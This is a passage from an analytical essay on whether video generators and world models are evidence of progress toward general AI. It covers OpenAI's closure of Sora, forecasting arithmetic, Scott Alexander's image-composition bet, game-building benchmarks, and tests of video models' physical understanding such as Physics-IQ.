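OpenAI also had commercial reasons for closing Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January. Reuters' *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney, sources say* adds that executives had debated Sora's future for some time because running it strained the rest of the company, which was preparing for a possible stock market listing. The closure also ended Disney's planned $1 billion investment, so OpenAI evidently placed a high value on using the computing power elsewhere.

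An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios at the time that the Sora team would continue to work on simulating the world for robotics. This fitted the company's claim in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that such simulation would be "critical" for training models with a deep understanding of the physical world.

By November OpenAI had changed its mind about robotics as well. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the company's researchers began the year assuming that the best approach was to build on models such as Sora. The company now says that its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, have turned out to work directly for robots, and it has moved its robotics researchers into the main research team.

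Sora may return through another company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI was discussing access to the model with a film start-up co-founded by Bill Peebles, the former head of the Sora team. Such a deal would provide some evidence about the market for video but almost none about general AI.

### What a company's spending can show

OpenAI's decision implies that its leaders expected more, at the time, from spending additional computing power on the GPT series than on Sora, though they may still have expected something from Sora. Brockman said the choice was about "sequencing and timing" and not the relative importance of the two lines of work. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes".

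Suppose a forecaster thinks a company with OpenAI's shortage of computing power and falling downloads would have an 80% chance of closing Sora if video contributed nothing to general AI, and a 70% chance if video contributed something useful but slowly. The likelihood ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14. If she assigned a 50% probability to the claim that video contributes nothing before the closure, she should raise it to only about 53% afterwards.

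The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* notes that Google and xAI pressed ahead with video while OpenAI was cutting it. Google earns money from many other products and can afford to pursue several kinds of model at once, so its spending doesn't settle the technical question any more than OpenAI's does.

The reorganisation of the robotics team is better evidence, because OpenAI gave a technical reason that contradicted its own earlier expectation. But the company is also under pressure to cut costs. According to Shao, it reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter and may go public in early 2027. It would be convenient for OpenAI to tell investors that one model does everything, though this may also be true.

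### Whether code is enough for physical tasks

Progress in language and code could continue for years without giving machines a good grasp of the physical world. Mitchell says language models make many mistakes when reasoning about space or interpreting maps. The feature that quotes her also describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests it had not learned a reliable map of the city.

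That experiment used a small, specialised model and is old for this field. GPT-6 Astra's work with robots is a more recent test, and it supports Brockman's side. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) describes the tests behind the change of strategy as simulated, and robots that succeed in simulation often fail with real objects. OpenAI plans to show its own humanoid robot in 2027. A public demonstration will be more persuasive if the robot has to work in an unfamiliar kitchen than if it repeats a rehearsed routine.

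Automated researchers might close the gap, but not by writing code alone. They would still need data from real robots, and a robot takes the same time to wash a pan however good the researcher is. Collecting this data would delay HLMI more than it would delay a general AI that only had to do office work.

### Short and long timelines

Brockman's view fits a short timeline and Marcus's a longer one. LeCun's is compatible with either, because his method might take decades to mature or might work within a few years now that it has substantial funding. A person who says that the latest video model "tells us nothing" about general AI may therefore expect it in 2029 or in 2060. It would be a mistake to count her among the sceptics on that basis, or to treat the closure of Sora as a reason to expect general AI later.

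A forecaster who is undecided between the two camps might give each a 50% chance of being right. If language and code are enough, she thinks general AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2032, and if they are not, a 10% chance, so her overall forecast is 35%. A new video generator that makes beautiful videos is about equally likely in either case, so her forecast stays at 35%.

Suppose a general-purpose language model learns to run a robot that tidies unfamiliar homes. She judges this twice as likely if language and code are enough as if they are not, so her weights become two-thirds and one-third, and her forecast rises to about 43%. If one of AMI's latent models did the tidying instead, she might leave the weights unchanged and raise the 10%, because the research LeCun considers necessary would be further along than she had thought.

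## The argument that general AI would make rich environments easy to produce

Events could also happen in the opposite order. General AI might arrive first, perhaps through language and code, and then produce films, games and simulated worlds as one of the many things it can do. The argument runs as follows:

1. General AI can do what skilled people do.
2. Skilled people build films, games and simulated worlds.
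3. Copies of a general AI are cheap and fast.
4. Such worlds will therefore follow soon after general AI.

People mostly make this argument informally, often in a sentence or two under a forecast about AI films. They ask what would stop AI from making a full-length film once models can improve themselves. The blogger Scott Alexander made a narrower version of the argument in 2025, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* on Astral Codex Ten. He expected image generators to handle very complicated requests once AI had enough agency to draw part of a picture, check it against the request and continue.

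The second premise is true, but it leaves out how many people the work takes. A big-budget game can occupy hundreds of people for years, so an AI that matched one skilled person would not be enough without the third premise. Suppose a game takes 300 people three years, or 900 person-years. Ten thousand copies of a general AI, working at human speed but around the clock, could do that work in about eight days if they could divide it perfectly. They couldn't, because animators have to wait for characters and testers for a game. Even if the project took fifty times as long, it would be finished in a little over a year.

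### Computing cost and real-time rendering

Generating the footage for a film can be inexpensive. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a film of about 108 minutes that its author made with Fable and Sol, language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. At ten cents a second, the price of Google's video generator Gemini Omni Flash, the footage in the film would cost $645.40. With the discarded footage included, the total would be $5,146.10, because only about one second in eight made the final cut.

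The author still thinks video generators are "pretty bad". Omni Flash makes clips of 4 to 12 seconds and cannot extend them. A general AI with better judgement might waste less footage, but it could not get better pictures out of a weak generator. It would have to improve the generator or build the scenes in 3D software. Improving the generator would take research and a training run, which could delay a good film until months after general AI arrives.

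The first general AI may also be scarce. When OpenAI ran short of computing power in 2026, it closed Sora and kept the capacity for its language models. A company with the first general AI might likewise use every copy for research, and then the AI would be able to make films well before anyone used it for that.

Interactive worlds also face a time limit. A computer can render a film overnight, but it must produce each frame of an interactive world within a few hundredths of a second. *Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes that a language model make the rare, difficult decisions, such as what happens to a city after a player assassinates its ruler, and write them into a program. The program then handles movement, collisions and other routine changes without calling the language model each time. Human game developers work in much the same way, writing a program in advance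 that produces the frames during play. The time limit is a serious obstacle only if a large video model has to generate every frame.

### Taste and missing data

A game can follow all its rules and still be dull. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave four coding systems written specifications for browser games. Automated tests checked whether the games followed the rules, and an AI judge compared recordings of the games for how well they presented their 3D worlds. People also played pairs of games built from the same specification, without knowing which system had made which, and chose the better one.

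| System | Rules (0–100) | 3D presentation, AI judge (0–100) | Expected win rate with players (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored almost the same on the rules, but players much preferred Astra's games. The AI judge also rated Kimi K3 well above GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, while players rated it below. A laboratory therefore can't yet assume that the public will agree when copies of an AI judge one another's work.

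A defender of the argument can reply that a general AI would ask people for their reactions. If a thousand volunteers each watched a different cut of a film on the same evening, the AI would have a thousand reactions by morning. Several such rounds would add weeks to a project. The objection from taste is therefore mainly a reason to expect a delay, unless the chosen definition of general AI includes systems that lack taste altogether.

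Missing data matters more for some environments than for others. Chen, Lin and Zhang point out that video doesn't record the rules behind the events it shows. Video of a game, for example, shows a sword hitting its target but not the code that checked the distance. Language models are trained on a lot of text about such rules, and they can make up the rules for an invented world.

A simulator for training robots has to match the real world, and a general AI would need measurements to know how a particular wet sponge slides across a particular pan. The second premise is also weaker here. People can make a convincing film of a surgical operation, but they can't build a simulator accurate enough to be a robot surgeon's only training. The argument is therefore much stronger for films and games than for worlds that must be correct in detail.

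### The constraint on forecasts

Anyone who accepts the argument has to keep two forecasts consistent. Let *G* be the date when general AI arrives and *M* the date of a milestone, such as a feature film made from a prompt. If general AI by definition does every task, including this one, *M* cannot be later than *G*. Every future in which general AI exists by a given year then also contains the milestone by that year, so for any year *t*:

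P(*M* by *t*) ≥ P(*G* by *t*)

A forecaster who gives general AI of this kind a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 must also give the film at least a 40% chance by then.

Weaker definitions leave room for a delay. One participant in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten defined general AI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. Film directors and game designers could all be in the remaining 10%. With a definition like this, the forecaster also needs to estimate how likely the milestone is to follow within some period. If she gives general AI 40% by 2030 and thinks there is a 90% chance that the film would follow within a year, then:

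P(*M* by 2031) ≥ 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36

The 36% is a minimum, because the film might be made without general AI. If she also gives the film a 50% chance by 2031 even without general AI by 2030, she must add 0.60 × 0.50, or 30 percentage points, for a total of at least 66%.

The same inequality also limits how likely general AI can be. Someone who gives the film only a 10% chance by 2031, and accepts the 90% figure, can give general AI by 2030 a probability of at most 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. Someone who thinks general AI is near but good AI films are far off has to lower the 90%. Lowering it to 50% raises the maximum probability of general AI to 20%, and lowering it to 20% raises the maximum to 50%. This position is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that rich media would soon follow general AI.

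The rule for medians is slightly looser. If general AI has a 50% chance of arriving by a given date, and the film has a 90% chance of following within a year, the film has at least a 45% chance of existing a year after that date. Its chance must reach 50% by a year after the chance of general AI reaches about 56%.

The two forecasts must also use compatible standards. A Manifold market on AI films in early 2028, which stood at 26% in April 2026, requires only that an AI exist that can make something more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film. A similar Manifold question about 2030 also requires that the public have access for less than roughly $100 per film. A general AI that spent $5,000 on each film could meet the first standard but not the second. After Sora appeared, one large holder of "no" shares in the 2028 market wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he was relying partly on an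 honest reading of "high quality" and "to a prompt", and partly on the difficulty of keeping several characters consistent.

This argument does not show that an early milestone means early general AI, because a specialised generator could make the film. A 90% chance of the film by 2031 is compatible with either a 5% or an 80% chance of general AI by 2030. AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess and Go but could not write a sentence. If a superb AI film appeared in 2028, it would remove this upper limit on the probability of general AI, but that alone would not be a reason to raise the forecast.

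### Alexander's bet on image composition

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could usually draw the things a user asked for, but it often combined them wrongly. If the user asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts into a whole with the relations a description specifies.

Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most such problems within months. A reader called Vitor replied that the generators lacked an internal world model, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI. On Vitor's view, *M* would come no earlier than *G*.

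They bet $100 on five prompts. One asked for digital art of a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert, and another for pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win if the best generator available on 1 June 2025, given ten attempts at each prompt, got every detail right for at least three of them.

Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he claimed to have won. He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the prompts for the cat in a top hat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so the prompts had asked for robots instead, and he was willing to be lenient about a robot that hardly looked like a farmer.

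Many readers were not convinced. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures, and only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the best llama, partly because some took the supposed bell for a globe. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer or that it was inside a cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim.

Progress was slower than many forecasters expected. The community forecast for Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, but the answer was no. In January 2024, Surge's Edwin Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that image models still had trouble with bells on tails and foxes in lipstick. DALL-E 3, the better of the two generators he tested, passed two prompts.

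In late 2024 a LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Google's newer model four out of five, but Alexander counted only three. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first attempt. The writer Gwern, whom both sides had accepted as judge, ruled that Alexander had won.

Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He noted that the bet's five prompts had been public for three years and might have been in the training data. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander had himself given GPT-4o a more complicated prompt, with a fox, a basketball,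 a newspaper and a raven, and it had made mistakes.

The result counts against Vitor's claim if "solving" compositionality means drawing the five scenes, because GPT-4o drew them and was not general AI. If it means following any description that a person could follow, Marcus's examples show that GPT-4o had not solved it. Forecasts about films could easily lead to the same argument over what counts as solved, because a film that delights most viewers may still contain a character whose scar changes sides.

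### Image generation inside a language model

The success of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose chat model, at generating images is some evidence that ability with language carries over to pictures. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) reports that the company trained its models on online images and text together so that they could use their knowledge of one when producing the other. A whiteboard in one of the sample images hints at the design. It shows a transformer, the type of network behind language models, passing its output to a diffusion model, which produces the pixels.

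In another example, the user pastes in a program that displays a banner with the words "I am 4-o" and asks for an image of what it means. To answer well, the model has to work out what the program would show before drawing it. A system that had only matched captions to pictures would have little basis for doing this. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-4o could also handle 10 to 20 objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with about five to eight. But the company picked some of its sample images from as many as 16 attempts.

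Alexander's tests do not show how much the language model contributed, because GPT-4o also differed from its rivals in data and training. By his own count, Imagen 3, which Google had built as a separate image generator, had already reached the three out of five he needed. Winning the bet therefore probably did not require a built-in language model, although having one may explain why GPT-4o won so easily.

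Later generators moved towards the planning that Alexander had described. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that lets the system reason, use tools and search the web before it produces a picture. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* notes that Google's Nano Banana Pro works similarly. Searching the web can improve a poster of this week's weather even if the drawing network is no better than before.

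### Worlds written as code

A language model can also make a world by writing a program. When a glass is filling under a tap, a frame-by-frame generator has to infer the water level from the frames still in its memory, so it may get the level wrong if the user looks away for long enough. A program can store the level as a number and keep updating it. If the tap supplies 20 millilitres a second and the user looks away for ten seconds, the program adds 200 millilitres.

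A program also applies the same rules every time. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, lists exact reproducibility and formal verification among the advantages of code. If an agent learns to walk through a wall, a developer can find the faulty rule and correct it. But code covers only what its author thought of. A falling glass won't shatter unless someone has written a rule for breaking, whereas a video model trained on footage of many falling glasses may generate the splinters without one.

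Some researchers combine the two methods. Fang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Code Plans, Diffusion Renders*, used GPT-6 Astra to turn a request into a set of rules and then into an untextured 3D world. A video generator produced footage of what a visitor would see along a chosen path. The system then projected the colours from the footage onto the surfaces of the 3D world, so that a sign on a wall looked the same when the visitor turned back to it. In one example a glass kept filling while out of view, and in another two visitors saw each other's actions.

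On WorldScore, a benchmark for generated worlds, the combined system averaged 87.9 out of 100, against 69.2 to 74.8 for three frame-by-frame systems. Its lead over the best rival shrinks from about 13 points to about 8 without one of the ten measures, the amount of motion, on which it scored 84.9 and the others all scored below 28. Fang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and did not include Genie 4. The glass and the sign were single examples that they chose.

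Still, a general-purpose model supplied the rules and geometry of these worlds, which supports the first premise. The realistic surfaces came from a specialised video model. Chen, Lin and Zhang divide the work the same way because production-quality 3D models, materials and animation are expensive to build, although their evidence is preliminary. If good video models already exist when general AI arrives, it can use them to make its worlds look real. Otherwise, it will have to develop them or do the work of an art department.

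### What coding agents could build in 2026

At the start of 2026, few people had tested whether AI could build games with professional tools. *GameDevBench* (2026), a benchmark published in February, suggested that researchers had neglected the question because it "seemed inconceivable until recently". By June, *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) had tested agents on 140 tasks in a real game engine, the software developers use to build games. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 55% on core mechanics and 39% on depth of content, and GPT-5.5 did about as well. The agents often produced the start of a game but had trouble expanding it into a complete one.

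*SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested six newer models on 247 tasks based on 41 finished games. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored highest on every type of task, with 50 out of 100 for building a game from a short brief, 60 for building one from a full design, and 83 for repairing a faulty game. The scoring rules differ somewhat between the tasks, but the results suggest that today's models are much better at repairing a game than at creating one.

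Opus 5's games from a short brief scored 81 on playability but only 28 on mechanics. The playability score depends partly on the model's own demonstrations of its game. For mechanics, the evaluators inspected the state of the game and replayed actions that worked in the original. A new game with a slightly different jump might fail such a replay and still be fun, so the 28 may understate how good the games were. But Opus 5 also left out many things the task required, and omissions were its most common type of mistake.

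The tests by Bai and colleagues were the closest to building a world from nothing. Each system started with an empty folder and a specification of up to about 5,000 words for a portion of a popular game, such as a single boss fight. A typical build took about three to eight hours, depending on the system, and the longest used 2.13 billion tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The systems almost never lost track of what they were supposed to build, even late in a long run.

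Their games were weaker in the areas that make a 3D world feel real. In 86% of the games, menus and transitions were clearer than the response to the player's controls. The systems could generate 3D objects with another AI tool, but only GPT-6 Astra got them working in finished games, and only in a small share. The two systems whose games players preferred had spent about 90% of their debugging on complete builds and tests in a browser, whereas Kimi K3 relied mainly on checks that never displayed a frame. This difference may explain the players' preference, which is plausible because a wall that blocks the camera is hard to notice without looking at the screen, but four systems are too few to be sure.

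Each of these benchmarks uses different tasks and rules, so their scores do not form a trend, but they suggest that a forecaster should allow different delays for different environments. Models that fall well short of general AI can already build a rough 3D game in an afternoon, so a 90% chance of good games within a year of general AI seems reasonable. She might say 70% for a studio-quality film, because the AI may first need a better video generator, and perhaps 30% for a simulator accurate enough to replace most real-world robot training. If she gives general AI a 40% chance by 2030, her forecasts for 2031 must be at least 36% for the games, 28% for the film and 12% for the simulator.

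## Do video generators learn how the world works?

A realistic video is better evidence about general AI if the model had to learn how the world works to make it. The Sora team thinks video models learn this, but a model that only imitated its training videos could also produce realistic clips of ordinary scenes. Researchers have therefore tested video models on motions outside their training data, on films of real experiments, and on visual puzzles.

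### Simulated balls and squares

Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled test in 2024. For *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, they built a simulator of coloured shapes, so they knew the exact laws of motion and everything the models had seen. Each video showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. They trained diffusion models of several sizes on 30,000 to 3 million videos of each kind. They then gave each model the first three frames of a new video and compared the speed of the ball it generated with the correct speed.

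When the new speeds and sizes fell within the range used in training, the models were almost perfect. For the rolling ball, a model with 310 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had an average error of 0.012 after training on 3 million videos, and 0.010 of that came from the measuring procedure. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it. If the model had learned that a rolling ball keeps its speed, it would have done equally well at any speed.

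Further experiments suggested that the models were copying the nearest training case. One model trained on fast balls that rolled in both directions. When it received the opening frames of a slow ball, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. Another model trained only on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 test cases, it turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls.

In similar tests that set other features against each other, colour counted most when the models matched a new case to an old one, followed by size, speed and finally shape. A crude comparison of pixels would also give shape little weight, because a ball and a square of the same colour and width differ only at the corners, which make up about a fifth of the square.

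The models did better when the missing cases lay between cases they had seen. If the training videos of collisions left out a block of speeds but covered the speeds around it, errors inside the block stayed small. This should help commercial models, because the internet contains so much video that most everyday scenes resemble several others. It would help general AI less, because general AI would have to cope with situations nobody has filmed.

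More varied training also helped the models to combine familiar things in new ways. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which fell and collided. That allows 70 combinations, and the team kept ten for testing. When the largest model had trained on six combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of the test combinations physically implausible. When it had trained on 60, the figure was 10%. For a smaller model trained on the same 60, it was 24%. The number of training videos also grew, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the result does not show whether variety or quantity mattered more, though Kang and colleagues emphasise variety.

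These models were tiny by current standards, with at most 456 million parameters, so their failures are weak evidence of what a generator in 2026 can do. But the experiment used known training data, so it could test the models on scenes known to be new to them. Outsiders testing Veo or Sora can't be sure a scene is new to the model, because they don't know what it was trained on.

### Physics-IQ and its 2026 revision

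For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They recorded each one twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model received the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description of the scene. It then had to generate the next five seconds.

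The resulting score, Physics-IQ, depends mainly on where, when and how much things move. To measure where, a program marks every pixel that changes during each video, then divides the number of pixels marked in both the real and the generated video by the number marked in either. If each video has 100 marked pixels and 50 of them are marked in both, the overlap is 50/150, or a third. Even two recordings of the same experiment differ a little, so the team scaled the score so that a second real recording gets 100.

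The best of the eight systems, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. To measure realism, the team showed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of the same scene and asked it to pick out the generated one. Gemini was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, when guessing would have given 50%, and 86.9% of the time for a version of Google's Lumiere, which scored 23.0 on physics.

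One clip from Runway's Gen 3 shows that a video can look good in every frame and still be physically impossible. In it, a burning match approaches a glass of water, and as the flame touches the surface, a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

Motamed and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy. But with only eight systems, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Gemini judged the realism rather than people, and its explanations were often wrong. Sora also lost points for cutting to other camera angles against instructions, because a cut changes pixels all over the frame and the scoring program counts this as movement.

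Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the test in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found problems in more than half of its samples. Some descriptions contradicted the video or left out something a person would need to know, such as a ball's speed. In other samples, the scoring program counted movement unrelated to the experiment. The team corrected these faults, wrote clearer prompts, changed the scoring formula and tested six newer models.

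| Model | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The two columns use different formulas, so only comparisons within a column mean much. On the revised test, the best model, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored about a third as high as a second real recording would. The comparison did not include Google's Veo or ByteDance's Seedance, so it doesn't show the best that video models could do in 2026.

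Sora 2's results show that these scores don't measure only a model's grasp of physics. In a single run in October 2025, soon after its release, Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original test, higher than any model in the table. By April 2026 it scored 12.7 on the same test. With the clearer prompts, which described a fixed camera in more detail, it scored 25.3 under the original formula. Rädsch and colleagues attribute that gain to less unwanted camera movement. Camera instructions can't teach a model physics, so the score partly measures how well a model follows directions.

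### Mazes and other puzzles

If a video model has learned general facts about objects and space, it should be able to use them for more than making videos. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Veo 3 for such abilities. The Google DeepMind team, which included three of the researchers behind Physics-IQ, gave the model a picture and an instruction and treated the video it produced as its answer. For a maze, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the path to a green one.

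Wiedemer and colleagues generated 18,384 videos for 62 informal tasks and seven that they measured more carefully. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove backgrounds and show which things float or burn, although nobody had trained it specifically for most of these tasks. They call working through a problem frame by frame a "chain of frames", by analogy with the chain of thought that language models write before they answer. They expect video models to become general-purpose systems for vision, as language models did for text.

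In mazes on a 5×5 grid, Veo 3 found a legal route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released roughly half a year earlier. That is fast progress, but ten attempts is a generous allowance. If all the mazes were equally hard, Veo 3 would need to succeed on only 14% of individual attempts to reach 78%, because 1 − 0.86¹⁰ is about 0.78. If some were easier than others, its average success rate per attempt would be higher. Anyone using the model would also have to check which of the ten answers was right.

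Veo 3 did less well on visual analogies, in which it had to see how one object changed and apply the same change to another. It could handle changes of colour and size, but it did worse on reflections and rotations than random guessing, which would be right one time in three. This suggests a consistent error.

A language model may account for some of Veo 3's successes, because Google's service used one to rewrite each prompt before passing it to Veo. Wiedemer and colleagues concede that the language model probably solved the Sudokus. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone. But when Gemini was given the maze as text, it did better than Veo 3 on small grids and fell behind only at 9×9. Working in pictures may therefore be an advantage for larger mazes.

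Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) were less impressed in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 cases in 12 categories, including geometry, reading charts and clicking buttons on a screen. Each model made six videos per case, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4. Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and the better version of Veo 3 averaged 1.45. Sora 2 scored 2.32 for visual stability but only 0.59 for following the instructions, so its videos often looked steady but gave the wrong answer.

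Veo 3 could trace a short path through a simple layout but took wrong turns on long routes with many branches. In one test of handling objects, it generated a new cucumber instead of using the one in the picture. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models mostly replay patterns and cannot yet reason reliably on their own, though they might help a reasoning model as a visual aid.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success on their informal tasks as a sign that the model has the ability, while Guo and colleagues average over all attempts. General AI would have to work reliably, so the averages are better evidence of how far these models were from it in 2025, though the jump from Veo 2 to Veo 3 better shows how quickly they were improving.

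MME-CoF is also small and depends on an AI grader. Its successor, *MME-CoF-Pro* (2026), expands the test to 303 cases and grades the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. A larger project, *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), avoids the need for an AI grader by using puzzles whose answers a program can check. In one, a dot in a maze must collect a key and then reach the door of the same colour. The models tested included Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and the best of them scored far below people.

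The researchers then trained an open model, Wan 2.2, on increasing numbers of puzzle videos. It improved even on kinds of puzzle it had not been trained on, which would be hard to explain if it were only copying the most similar example. According to an analysis that the project cites, the early steps of noise removal keep several possible solutions open and later steps discard the wrong ones. But Wan 2.2's gains levelled off below human performance, and the researchers suspect a basic limitation of current video models. They added data to only one model, so a larger or different one might do better.

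### Appearance and approximate physics

A video generator can produce realistic videos without understanding how the world works, because ordinary videos rarely require it to know exactly what should happen. Few viewers could say to within ten centimetres where a bouncing ball should land, but most would notice a waxy face at once. A company that improves its model according to viewers' preferences will therefore fix the face first. Kang and colleagues found a similar problem with a ball that could only just fit through a gap. When the ball and the gap differed in size by about a pixel, their models generated outcomes that looked plausible but were wrong.

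Another difficulty is that a model trained only on videos cannot change something and observe the result, so it may have trouble distinguishing causes from things that merely occur together (Motamed et al.). For example, umbrellas and rain appear in the same clips, but opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain. *World Models* treats it as an open question whether watching is enough or whether a system also has to act.

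A defender of video models can reply that people rely on approximate physics too. Kang and colleagues themselves note that scientists took centuries to formulate Newton's laws, whereas even a child can predict everyday events by combining past experiences. If general AI needs only a person's intuitive grasp of physics, a test that demands exact speeds outside the training range is too strict. Physics-IQ could also be too strict, because it can mark down a video that is physically possible but differs from the recording.

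This answer works well for errors of degree but less well for the blue ball that became a square, because a person's rough prediction would still be about a ball. The candle that appeared from nowhere is a similar mistake. Such errors matter for general AI because a plan is useless if the objects in it change identity halfway through.

Defenders can also point to rising scores. Sora scored 10.0 on the original Physics-IQ test, and its successor scored 42.8 in the October 2025 run. Motamed and colleagues expected physical understanding to improve as models trained on more varied video, and the experiment with new combinations supports that expectation. The evidence suggests that video generators learn a good deal of approximate physics, most reliably for familiar kinds of scene. A realistic clip of a familiar scene is therefore weak evidence of understanding compared with a correct prediction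 of an unusual one, such as the scene with the dominoes and the duck.

### Whether learning to generate images helps with other tasks

A model with excellent intuitive physics might still be poor at law or mathematics, so forecasts of general AI depend partly on whether training on images and video improves a system's other abilities. Researchers can test this with unified multimodal models, which both interpret and generate images. They add image generation to a model's training and measure how its other skills change.

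*UnifiedVisual* (2025) tested the effect of adding increasing amounts of image-generation data to a fixed set of 120,000 image-understanding training examples. Models trained with more generation data scored steadily higher on POPE, a test of whether a model claims to see objects that are not in a picture. But these models had also trained on more data overall, so the improvement might have come from seeing more images rather than from learning to generate them.

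*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) compares a model trained to both understand and generate images with one trained only to understand them. The jointly trained model did better at understanding, especially on tasks that depend heavily on vision. When the researchers froze the networks and examined their internal representations of images, they found that joint training had produced more coherent regions for objects and a clearer spatial layout. This suggests that learning to generate images helps understanding because drawing an object, such as a cup, requires representing where its edges are.

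A third experiment, in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), found almost no benefit from learning to generate images. The researchers held the amount of language training fixed and added image generation, and scores on language tests barely changed. They then ran a similar test of image understanding, starting from a model that could already handle text. Results on general questions, knowledge, charts and vision-heavy tasks again rose and fell slightly, without a trend. The models that learned to generate images also received more training overall, which might have been expected to help them, so the lack of improvement is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit in this setting.

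The disagreement over vision-heavy tasks may come from differences in model design. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites controlled studies in which the benefit depends on how well the model's representations of images line up across the two tasks and on which parts of the network specialise. It also cites work on "modal aphasia", in which a model learns to reproduce an image accurately but cannot reliably describe it from memory. Such a model might draw a circuit's wiring correctly but wrongly answer a written question about it.

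Learning to generate images may modestly improve a model's vision, but none of these experiments shows that it makes a model better at mathematics, programming or planning. Language ability barely changed in the one experiment that measured it.

### A result that would count for more

A more informative experiment would train two copies of the same network on the same text, images and videos, with the same total computing power. One copy would learn to generate the images and videos. The other would spend that part of its training answering questions about them, or predicting a compressed description of the kind LeCun favours. The experiment would then test how well both copies reason about unfamiliar problems in text.

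Neither copy should be allowed to draw during the test. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) explains that generating pictures can help either during training or while a model works on an answer. If a model solved a geometry problem by sketching it, the sketch would have been useful, but the success wouldn't show that generative training had improved the model's reasoning in general. The researchers should also repeat the experiment at several model sizes, because an advantage that grew with size would matter much more for forecasts than one that faded.

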